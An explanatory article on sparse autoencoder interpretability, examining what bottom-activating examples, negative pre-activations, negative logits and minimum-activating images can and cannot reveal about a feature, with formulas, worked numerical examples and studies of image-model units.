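# What Bottom-Activating Examples Show About a Sparse Autoencoder Feature

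## Sparse autoencoder features and the two ends of an activation scale

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rebuild a language model's internal numbers from a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script or a particular bridge. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text and read the excerpts on which the feature's value is highest, called its top-activating examples. Its bottom-activating examples are the excerpts on which the value is lowest.

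Feature activations in a standard SAE are never negative, so the bottom of a feature's scale is zero, the value it takes on almost all text. Any "most negative" examples of a feature must therefore have been sorted by some other number, and what they can show depends on which number was used.

### Activation vectors and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. One can picture a vector of $d$ numbers as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space.

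Most numbers in the list do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron here is one hidden unit of the model's MLP, or feed-forward, layer. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space. A space with many dimensions has room for a great number of nearly perpendicular directions, and they interfere little as long as only a few are in use at once. For example, a model answering a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream* might draw on the concepts of Shakespeare, literature and nature, and on very little else (Hussein, Raval and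 colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*).

Written out, the idea is that an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is roughly a sum of feature directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of it present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Some evidence for directions predates SAEs, such as the finding that adding and subtracting word vectors gives sensible results. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models really consist of such features or whether features are only a convenient description. Every direction has an opposite, $-\mathbf{d}_i$, but the sum above can use it only if $f_i$ can be negative, which a standard SAE does not allow.

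### How a sparse autoencoder works

The SAE takes in one activation vector at a time. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, its first half, the encoder, multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and adds a bias:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

This gives one number per feature, the pre-activation, which can have either sign. An activation function $\sigma$ then decides which features count as active, and its output is the list of activations:

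$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from those activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the fixed vector that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. (Some designs also subtract a bias from $\mathbf{x}$ before encoding it.)

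Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. The loss has two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on using many features, weighted by $\lambda$. The earlier SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active features. Training uses only the vectors and the loss, without a list of concepts, and people attach meanings to the features afterwards.

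Three activation functions are standard:

- ReLU passes a positive pre-activation on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.
- JumpReLU passes on a pre-activation that exceeds a positive threshold, which each feature learns for itself, and turns anything lower into zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for the token and turns all the others into zero.

All three output only zero or positive values. TopK needs an extra step to guarantee this, because the $k$ largest pre-activations could include a negative one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) therefore also apply a ReLU in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, though they note that for reasonable choices of $k$ the largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

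A feature's pre-activation is often slightly above zero even when the thing the feature represents is absent. ReLU would pass these small values through as false positives, so JumpReLU sets pre-activations below a threshold to zero. An activation of zero therefore covers a wide range of cases. If the threshold is 1, for example, tokens with pre-activations of 0.9, −0.1 and −6 all get an activation of zero.

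### How researchers make a list of examples

To list a feature's top-activating examples, researchers run the model and the SAE over a corpus and record the feature's activation on every token. They score each excerpt, normally by its highest token activation, and rank the excerpts from highest to lowest. They remove near-duplicates, because a web corpus holds many copies of the same passages, and display the remaining excerpts with some text on either side of the peak token.

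Papers differ in how they choose examples. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Besides the highest-scoring excerpts, they sampled others at random from evenly spaced bands between the feature's maximum and zero. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, searched 1.5 billion tokens, cut the text into 64-token windows, and kept the five strongest activations plus five drawn at random from the rest. They added the random five because the strongest contexts are often nearly alike, which can lead the language model that writes the label to describe a surface pattern. Language models commonly write the labels. Many of those on Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for a great many features, come from OpenAI models that were given the top activations and asked to explain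 them, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*.

All these methods use tokens where the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues' reason is that features are active so rarely that inactivity is the default, so activity is what needs explaining.

Sorting the same activations from the bottom therefore produces nothing useful, because almost all of them are zero. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs examined in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) have 16,384 features each, of which only 10 to 20 are active at a time, so the average feature is at zero on about 99.9 percent of tokens. Many features are active even less often. One Neuronpedia page covers 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, a little over 3.1 million tokens, and lists its feature as active on 0.003 percent of them. At that rate, roughly a hundred tokens score above zero and the rest tie. Ranking whole prompts does not help,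 because more than 24,000 of them would contain no active token. Software that returns the "lowest twenty" has to break the tie somehow, perhaps by the order in which the corpus was stored, so any theme those twenty excerpts share comes from that order or from chance.

A bottom list is informative only if it uses a value that can fall below zero. It also has to rank excerpts by their lowest token value instead of the usual highest one. Reversing the usual ranking would select excerpts in which no token scores high, and these may not contain the lowest-scoring token in the corpus.

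### What "negative" can refer to

Four different quantities can be negative, and writers do not always make clear which one they sorted.

- The pre-activation $\pi_i$ of a feature in a standard SAE. The encoder computes it for every token, so a researcher can record it before the activation function removes it. The decoder never receives it, and the reconstruction is the same at −0.5 as at −5.
- The activation of a feature in a signed SAE, which is an SAE whose features may take values of either sign. Here the negative number does reach the decoder and subtracts a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$ from the reconstruction.
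- The activation of a neuron in the language model itself. In many current models the neurons are gated: each one's value is the product of a gate and a second signal, and it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Later layers of the model compute with that value whether or not anyone trains an SAE.
- The projection $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ of the raw activation vector on a decoder direction. It measures how far the vector points along or against the direction, with no encoder, bias or threshold involved.

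A feature's pre-activation and the activation vector's projection onto its decoder direction can have opposite signs. The pre-activation uses the feature's encoder weights, which need not match its decoder direction. Gao and colleagues start with the two matched, but they can diverge during training. The pre-activation also includes a bias. If the dot product of the encoder weights and the vector is 1.5 and the bias is −2, the pre-activation is −0.5, even though the vector points partly in the same direction as the encoder weights. A negative pre-activation may therefore mean only that this dot product was positive but too small to overcome the bias.

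Negative influences on a standard feature are easy to miss because the feature's output is cut off at zero. Zhuo and colleagues encountered this problem in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They wanted to divide each feature's activation among the experts that produced it. An expert can raise or lower a feature's activation, but a large enough negative contribution makes the feature inactive, and their records covered only active features. Statistics on the negative contributions would therefore have been biased, so they kept only the positive ones.

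Researchers can also set an activation to a negative value by hand. Templeton and colleagues did this in steering experiments, where they fixed a feature at a chosen value while the model ran. A negative value added a negative multiple of the feature's direction to the model's vector. The encoder never outputs negative values on text from a corpus, so this practice yields no bottom-activating examples.

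Reversing a feature's direction does not necessarily reverse its meaning either. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, state that standard SAEs do not store opposite concepts as opposite signs of one feature. They trained language models to describe features from their decoder directions, then gave them some reversed directions. The description "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". The new descriptions stay close to the original topics. These examples are weak evidence about what reversed directions mean in general, because they were selected and the models were trained only on unreversed directions. They do show that one cannot assume a reversed direction will have the opposite meaning.

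### Negative logits and weak positive activations

Feature pages on Neuronpedia list "negative logits", the output tokens that a feature makes less likely when it is active. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The list comes from multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, the table that converts internal vectors into scores for output tokens. Interpretability researchers call this method the logit lens. It produces one number for each token in the vocabulary. The smallest numbers give the negative logits, and the largest give the "positive logits", tokens that the feature makes more likely. A newcomer can easily mistake the negative logits for bottom-activating text, but the calculation uses no corpus and no negative activation.

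Even the zero point can be a convention. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's logits so that their median is zero. A negative logit on this scale means the feature favours the token less than it favours the typical token.

Two feature pages show that the list of negative logits has little to do with low-scoring text. On the Neuronpedia page mentioned earlier, the positive logits are spellings of "dashboard", with scores up to 2.17. The negative logits reach only −0.36 and include "EconPapers", "wine" and "Bitter", which look like noise. Another Neuronpedia page, for a feature labeled "documentation links and related topics", has "Introduction" and "Installation" among its positive logits and "documentation" and "official" among its negative ones. A likely explanation is that the feature is active just after words like "documentation",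 where a page title tends to come next and a repetition does not. Someone who mistook the negative list for bottom-activating text would instead conclude that the feature is lowest on documentation, the opposite of its label.

Negative logits sometimes have a theme. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, features' negative logits are often uninterpretable, and the positive and negative lists rarely both make sense. It also describes "suppression features", whose main effect may be to make certain tokens less likely. For one feature, which often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his", the ten most negative logits are mostly terms related to women. These logits describe the feature's effect on the next word, but they don't show which text gives the feature its lowest pre-activation. They also capture only part of that effect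 because, as *Query Lens* (2026) points out, the logit lens measures a feature's direct contribution to the output and leaves out what happens when later parts of the model process the feature.

The other source of confusion is the weakest positive activations, which tend to occur on text loosely related to the top examples. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 25 percent of the tokens on which the feature is barely active and 98 percent of those on which its activation exceeds 5. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on sentences about sending troops and carrying out an attack.

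Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They list several possible causes, including that activation strength encodes the model's confidence, that the text is a marginal case of the concept, and that the SAE separates features imperfectly. They don't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful. Whatever the cause, a weak positive activation adds a little of the feature's decoder direction to the reconstruction, whereas a negative activation in a signed SAE subtracts some.

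## Image models: what least-activating pictures add

By 2017, several years before SAEs became a common tool for studying language models, researchers were already comparing the images that most and least activated a unit in an image model. The standard design then was the convolutional network, which passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer has many channels, each of which applies one small pattern detector at every position in the image. Averaging a channel's values over all positions gives one number per image, which researchers can use to rank photographs. Researchers use "unit" for both a channel and a single hidden unit in the network's final layers.

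These networks usually apply a ReLU to each unit. The value before the ReLU can be negative, and ranking photographs by it gives the unit's minimum-activating images. These are the counterpart of bottom-activating text.

### Both ends of the scale side by side

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) studied GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It compared two ways of finding out what a unit responds to. One is to search a collection for the photographs that give the unit its highest values. The other, optimisation, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's value, producing a synthetic picture.

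Optimisation helps to separate what causes a high value from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. For example, the top photographs for one unit left it unclear whether the unit responded to buildings or to the sky around them. The advantage of photographs is that a collection contains images from every part of the scale, whereas optimisation normally yields one extremely positive picture and, with some ingenuity, one very negative picture.

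To illustrate that range, Olah and colleagues arranged images for the buildings-or-sky unit from lowest activation to highest. They started with a picture optimised for a very negative value, then showed the photographs with the lowest values, some slightly below zero, some slightly above zero, those with the highest values, and finally a picture optimised for a high value. They did not interpret the low end, and used the layout only to show the variety that a single optimised picture misses.

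The photographs with activations near zero make the layout more useful than a list of minimum-activating images. A theme that appears among the lowest photographs but not among those slightly below zero is related to very low values, while a theme that appears in both groups may just be common in the collection.

Few publications copied the layout. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that authors often showed a single maximally activating image, sometimes several, and only occasionally added minimally activating ones.

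### When a low value is informative

Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017) measured how much low values can reveal about an image. In *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, they ran 11 image collections through VGG16, another classifier trained on ImageNet, and recorded the values of 12,416 units for every image. The images in each collection were labelled by class, such as species of bird. For every unit and every class, they compared the unit's values on that class with its values on the rest of the collection.

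Their measure was a signed version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D(u,c) = \pm \max_v \left| P_c(v) - P_{\text{rest}}(v) \right|$$

Here $P_c(v)$ is the share of images in class $c$ on which unit $u$ has a value of at most $v$, and $P_{\text{rest}}(v)$ is the same share for all other images. $D$ is positive if the class tends to have higher values than the rest and negative if it tends to have lower ones. If 90 percent of the images in a class fall below some value but only 20 percent of the other images do, and this is the largest gap, $D$ is −0.7. A $D$ of −1 means that the two distributions do not overlap. Because $D$ compares groups of images, it can be negative even for a unit whose values never fall below zero.

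Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues explain that a unit detecting something a class never contains gets a strongly negative $D$ only if the unit is usually high on the other images. In a collection of whales and clownfish, the most negative units for whales would be the ones that respond to clownfish, probably through their orange patterns. A wheel detector has similar values on both classes because neither contains wheels, so its $D$ is close to zero.

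The effect also appears in VGG19, a slightly deeper version of the same network. One unit near the output seems to respond to colourful flying animals on branches, judging by the ImageNet images that activate it most. In a collection of 200 bird species, this unit had some of its most negative results for four species, all dull-coloured birds found on water or near the coast. In a collection of flowers, one unit responded to radial orange and red patterns and another to wide petals. Both were unusually low on the spear thistle, which has neither those patterns nor wide petals.

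The four bird species form a recognisable group, which may be because they lack what the unit responds to, in a collection where most other birds have it. This explanation is simpler than the one that someone who saw only the minimum-activating images might reach, that the unit detects dull-coloured water birds and responds to them negatively. The same unit would probably have a different set of lowest images in a collection of furniture. These are a few hand-picked cases that the researchers interpreted by eye, but they show that low-scoring images can have a theme because they all lack the same thing.

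Strongly negative results are easiest to find in a narrow collection, such as one of birds or flowers, where many visual patterns occur in most classes. They are rarer in a broad collection, where few patterns are common to most classes and missing from only a few. Each unit can have strongly negative results for only a small number of classes, because if it were low on most of the collection, low values would be normal and would no longer distinguish any class.

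Weaker negative results were common everywhere. To estimate how many could be due to chance, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues shuffled the class labels, counted again, and chose the cut-off that best separated the real labels from the shuffled ones. In the bird collection, the negative cut-off was −0.155, and an average class had about 2,400 more units below it with real labels than with shuffled ones. The excess on the positive side was about 2,300 units. The negative excess was larger in ten of the 11 collections. Low values are therefore informative about what an image shows, although a gap of 0.155 is small and of little use for judging any one image.

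Final-layer units are more like SAE features, because training made each one's output high for a few classes and low for most. On datasets similar to ImageNet, these units gave more negative outputs than positive, but the most extreme outputs were positive.

This imbalance is much larger for an SAE feature. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1 percent of all tokens. If it is never active on some small category of text, $D$ for its activations can fall only to about −0.001, because the gap between that category and the rest can be at most about 0.001. If it were always active on the category, $D$ would be almost 1. An activation of zero is therefore nearly useless as a description of ordinary text. It is more informative in a narrow corpus where the feature is usually active, such as a collection of Arabic documents for an Arabic-script feature.

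### Experiments with human participants

Borowski and colleagues tested whether example images help people predict a unit's behaviour. They mainly aimed to compare optimised pictures with ordinary photographs, but their design also relied on minimum-activating images.

In each trial, a participant saw nine minimum-activating reference images for a unit on one side of the screen and nine maximum-activating ones on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant chose the one they thought would also activate the unit strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and then learned the right answer. The researchers described the task to people without a technical background as picking a computer program's "favorite" image. To select the photographs, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet images by each unit's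 average value before the ReLU, so the lowest images had negative values rather than tying at zero.

Ten people with experience of image networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units of GoogLeNet. They chose correctly in 92 percent of trials when the reference images were photographs and in 82 percent when they were optimised pictures. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

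These scores do not show whether participants recognised the high image directly or recognised the low image and chose the other one. Several participants reported doing the latter. If a unit's top photographs seem unrelated but its bottom photographs all show vertical stripes, someone could score 100 percent on it without learning anything about what activates it.

The researchers ran a second experiment partly because of these reports. It covered 80 units and had 23 participants, 13 of them without a technical background. Participants saw either one or nine maximum-activating images, with or without the same number of minimum-activating ones. They were correct in 73 percent of trials with one maximum-activating photograph and in 91 percent with nine photographs from each end. Showing more images and adding minimum-activating ones both tended to improve accuracy, so the minimum-activating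 images account for only part of the 18-point difference. Even that part may have come from participants ruling out the wrong answer more easily, because it was always a minimum-activating image.

A unit can have a recognisable theme at each end of its activation range without the two themes being opposites in any ordinary sense. For the units that participants found easiest, Borowski and colleagues describe contrasts such as dogs and humans, food and cats, or round and angular shapes. Food and cats are not natural opposites, unlike the horizontal and vertical stripes that one unit in an early layer seemed to contrast. The themes can even overlap, as in one unit where eyes appeared in the optimised pictures for both the lowest and the highest values.

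A follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), left out the least-activating pictures. Participants saw nine maximum-activating references and two copies of another strongly activating photograph. Each copy had a 90-by-90-pixel patch in the average colour of the pixels it covered. The researchers placed one patch where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

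The study's 323 crowdworkers were correct in 60 percent of trials without references and in 66 to 67 percent with them, whether the references were photographs, optimised pictures or a mixture. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63 percent. The task differs from the earlier one in several ways, so the missing minimum-activating images cannot explain the whole drop. But the result suggests that the earlier scores depended heavily on the contrast between two extremes.

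*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the largest of these studies, returned to that contrast and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 participants, covering 767 units in nine image models. With nine photographs from each end of the scale as references, participants were correct about 80 percent of the time for every model, and newer or larger models did no better than GoogLeNet. Accuracy fell sharply when the two new images came from less extreme parts of the scale, so people who can recognise the extremes evidently do not reliably understand the values in between.

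In these experiments, people could often tell the two extremes apart, but that doesn't establish whether the low end has a meaning of its own. None of the experiments tested this directly, which would mean showing people only minimum-activating references and asking them to tell a new minimum-activating image from one near the middle of the scale.

### Maximally tense images

The lowest values may also be the wrong place to look for what inhibits a unit. The ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so training does not directly push one kind of image to −100 and another to −1. The order of images at the bottom may be a by-product of weights that serve some other purpose.

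A unit's value before the ReLU can be written as

$$z = E - I$$

where $E$ is the sum of everything that raises the value and $I$ is the sum of everything that lowers it. (A constant bias can count towards either.) Inhibition affects the output only when there is enough excitation for it to cancel. The following invented values show the consequence:

| Image | Excitation $E$ | Inhibition $I$ | Value before ReLU | Output | Output without inhibition |
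|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum-activating | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Minimum-activating | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 | 1 |
| Tense | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inhibition makes the most difference to the tense image, which would otherwise have activated the unit strongly. But its value is zero, the same as an unrelated image's, so it appears at neither end of the ranking.

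Maximally tense images strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. To find them, a researcher must look at the contributions to the unit's value as well as the value itself. For a single layer, each contribution is an input multiplied by its weight, so the researcher can add up the positive and negative contributions separately and search for images where both sums are large in magnitude. Across several layers, the researcher needs an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of an image or each earlier unit contributed to the result. Separating the contributions by sign can then show which parts of an image excite the unit and which inhibit it.

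For example, suppose a unit responds to dogs and is inhibited by cat-like patterns. A picture of a cat alone might give the lowest value, but the unit would have been inactive on it even without that inhibition. An image containing both animals, or an animal that resembles both, would show the inhibition changing the output.

A related approach uses the weights between units. If one unit has a large negative weight to a second unit, the images that most activate the first suggest what inhibits the second. This avoids ranking values that the ReLU discards, but it does not show whether the two units are ever active on the same image.

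Superposition makes tense images harder to interpret, because an unrelated concept can activate a unit by accident and other weights may cancel that interference. Suppose pictures of cars slightly activate the dog unit because the two directions overlap, and a negative contribution from wheels cancels the effect. The positive and negative sums could both be large, but this would not mean that the network treats wheels as the opposite of dogs.

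The same reasoning applies to text and standard SAE features. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, a recipe might have the lowest pre-activation in a corpus. But a passage about another red suspension bridge could reveal more about inhibition, if most of its content excites the feature and a few details keep it inactive.

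## Standard sparse autoencoders: what happens below zero

Suppose a recipe has the lowest pre-activation in a corpus for a Golden Gate Bridge feature, say −7. The SAE clips this to zero, so the feature adds nothing to the reconstruction. The order of values below zero is meaningful only if training or the structure of the model's activation vectors makes it so.

### Training and the values below zero

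Training changes a weight only when a small change in that weight would alter the loss. In a ReLU SAE, one token contributes the following gradient to the encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ of feature $i$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,\sigma'(\pi_i)\,\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function, which is 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 for a negative one. At −7 the slope is 0, so the product is 0. Moving the pre-activation to −6.9 would change neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity penalty. The token does not affect the feature's decoder direction either, because the gradient for that direction is proportional to the activation, which is also 0.

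The encoder weights still change during training, because other tokens activate the feature. Each change also shifts the pre-activations of the inactive tokens, but these shifts do not affect the loss as long as the values stay below zero. If an unrelated token has a pre-activation of 0.3, the sparsity penalty lowers it until it reaches zero and then has no further effect. Training therefore does not order the values below zero, and the same objection applies to ReLU units in image models.

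In the original JumpReLU design, this untrained region extends above zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalize the number of active features, but this penalty gives the encoder weights no gradient. It affects only the thresholds, and only through pre-activations inside a narrow window around each threshold. They set the window's width to 0.001, for activation vectors scaled to a mean square of 1. With a threshold of 1, a token with a pre-activation of 0.9 is outside the window and contributes no more to training than a token at −6.

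Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a different way to train JumpReLU SAEs, and it is the main exception. The window is much wider, reaching 1 above and below the threshold, and tokens inside it can change the encoder weights as well. Thresholds start at about 1.1, so at first the window runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. It includes negative values only for a feature whose threshold falls below 1 during training. The loss also has an extra term, the "pre-act loss", which applies a small penalty to inactive features so that fewer of them stop activating altogether. In the notation used here, with $\theta_i$ for the threshold, it is roughly

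$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

This term does push up the score of a token at −7, but it pushes equally hard at −2, so swapping the scores of two inactive tokens would leave the total penalty unchanged. (Anthropic's printed formula has the activation $f_i$ in place of $\pi_i$. Read literally, it gives all of a feature's inactive tokens the same penalty, so it doesn't order them either.) SAELens, a public library for training SAEs, now supports the method, according to the post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*.

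In a TopK SAE, the main loss trains a feature's encoder weights only on tokens where the feature's pre-activation is among the $k$ largest. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss for dead features, defined as those that have not activated in 10 million tokens. This loss trains the dead features with the largest pre-activations to model the SAE's reconstruction error. It doesn't train features that activate occasionally, so their low values remain as untrained as under ReLU.

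*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives all three activation functions from the same kind of problem, which is to find the best sparse sum of directions with an infinite penalty on negative amounts. Because of that penalty, the best activation for a vector that points away from a feature's direction is zero.

### Which texts score lowest

The values below zero are not random, even though training does not order them. They follow from the encoder weights and from what else is in the text. Suppose that an activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

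$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

To get the pre-activation of one particular feature, with encoder vector $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$, take the dot product of $\mathbf{w}$ with both sides and add the bias:

$$\pi(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = \sum_j f_j\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j) + b$$

$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$ is the overlap between the encoder vector and the direction of feature $j$. Each unit of feature $j$ in the text changes the score by that amount. The lowest-scoring texts are therefore those in which other features with negative overlap are strong, and even a weakly negative overlap can be enough if the feature is strong.

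This example uses invented numbers. It has a feature for hot weather with a bias of −1, and four texts, each with at most one feature that matters.

| Text | Strength $f_j$ | Overlap $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$ | Product | Pre-activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A heatwave (the feature's own concept) | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| A text with no relevant feature | 0 | – | 0 | −1 |
| A blizzard (the conceptual opposite) | 10 | −0.4 | −4 | −5 |
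| A software licence (unrelated but strong) | 30 | −0.2 | −6 | −7 |

The software licence has the lowest score, although the blizzard's negative overlap is twice as strong. If the corpus contains many licences, they could fill the bottom list and give it a clear theme. That would show only that legal language has a strong feature of its own, whose direction happens to overlap negatively with this encoder vector. A reader might wrongly conclude that the hot-weather feature contrasts hot weather with legal language.

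A text can also reach the bottom without any single strong feature. Twenty features, each with a strength of 5 and an overlap of −0.05, together lower the score by 5, and the bias brings it to −6. Different sets of weak features can produce similar scores, so these texts may have nothing in common.

In practice, an SAE never rebuilds the vector perfectly, so the sum also includes the dot product of the unexplained remainder with $\mathbf{w}$. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, include this remainder when they expand the pre-activation of an active feature in the same way. They also point out that the encoder overlap depends on direction, so the licence feature can lower the hot-weather feature's score even if the hot-weather feature has no effect on the licence feature's.

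Researchers can use the expansion to check a bottom list. For each text, they can multiply every other feature's activation by its overlap and see which products are the most negative. If a single licence feature accounts for most of the score in every excerpt, the theme comes from that feature. If the remainder accounts for most of it, the SAE cannot explain the low score.

### Where negative overlaps come from

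Some overlap is an accidental result of superposition, but it is usually small. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a strength of 30 would change the score by only 0.6. An overlap of −0.2 between unit vectors is unlikely to be an accident of this kind, though it could still have nothing to do with opposite meanings.

One source is the need to tell similar concepts apart. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the more closely a feature's direction resembles another feature's, the more its encoder vector differs from its decoder direction. The paper's explanation is that the encoder vector has to reduce interference from the similar feature. For instance, the encoder vector of a hot-weather feature might subtract for hot food, since otherwise a curry recipe would activate the feature. A text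 full of references to hot food could then score well below zero, and the bottom list would contain texts about similar concepts rather than opposite ones.

Another possible source is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Suppose an SAE has features for birds and for penguins. Both should be active on a text about penguins, but the SAE can use one fewer feature if the penguin feature's decoder direction includes the bird direction and the bird feature stays inactive. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a simple pair of features like this, the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases. The bird feature can stay inactive if its encoder vector has a negative overlap with the direction specific to penguins. If that negative contribution is larger than the positive one from the general bird direction, the score drops below zero, so the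 bottom list of a bird feature could include texts about birds.

Training has the least control over the overlaps that matter most for a bottom list. Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 16,384 features in each. When the encoder and decoder could differ, the encoder overlap was close to zero for pairs of features that were often strongly active together. This makes sense, because any overlap within such a pair would distort the activations of both. But a bottom list shows texts on which the feature is inactive and another feature is strongly active. If two features are never active together, a positive overlap may cause false activations, which training will reduce, but a negative overlap does not increase the training loss. This last step extrapolates from their theory, which covers only active features.

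### How low is unusually low

The size of a negative pre-activation is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the feature. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder's dot product into a constant part and a part that varies from token to token, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector:

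$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

In their example, one dimension of the vector is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero by about 1. An encoder weight of −0.01 on that dimension contributes about −10 every time, so the feature is never active. It would still have a bottom list, and every text on it would have a strikingly negative score. Such large offsets are much less of a problem in language models than in some other models. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found that almost none of the features were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins.

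A milder constant can arise during training. A 2024 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes encoders whose input had a consistent nonzero value for some neurons. Encoder weights with the opposite sign to that value acted as an additional negative bias.

Constants of this kind shift all of a feature's scores by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But they make it misleading to compare scores across features or to treat zero as a natural midpoint. For example, a score of −7 is unusual for a feature whose median score is −1 but ordinary for one whose median is −6.

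### Sorting by the encoder or by the decoder

A researcher could instead sort texts by the projection on the feature's decoder direction, $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. The expansion has the same form, except that $\mathbf{d}_i$ takes the place of the encoder vector and the bias disappears:

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_j f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The two rankings would agree, apart from the effect of the remainder, if each encoder vector pointed the same way as its decoder direction, but often it does not. A comment on the post *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda as finding a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two (an angle of 60 degrees). Nanda attributes the difference to their separate roles, since the encoder vector has to detect the feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, and the decoder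 direction has to approximate the feature's true direction regardless of what else lies nearby. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) likewise treats a feature as a pair of vectors, one that determines when the feature is active and one that determines what it adds.

The order can change in the hot-weather example. Suppose the decoder direction has an overlap of −0.6 with the direction for blizzards and 0.1 with the direction for software licences. The blizzard text's projection is then 10 × −0.6 = −6, and the licence text's is 30 × 0.1 = 3. The blizzard text now has the lowest value and the licence text's value has become positive, although neither text has changed.

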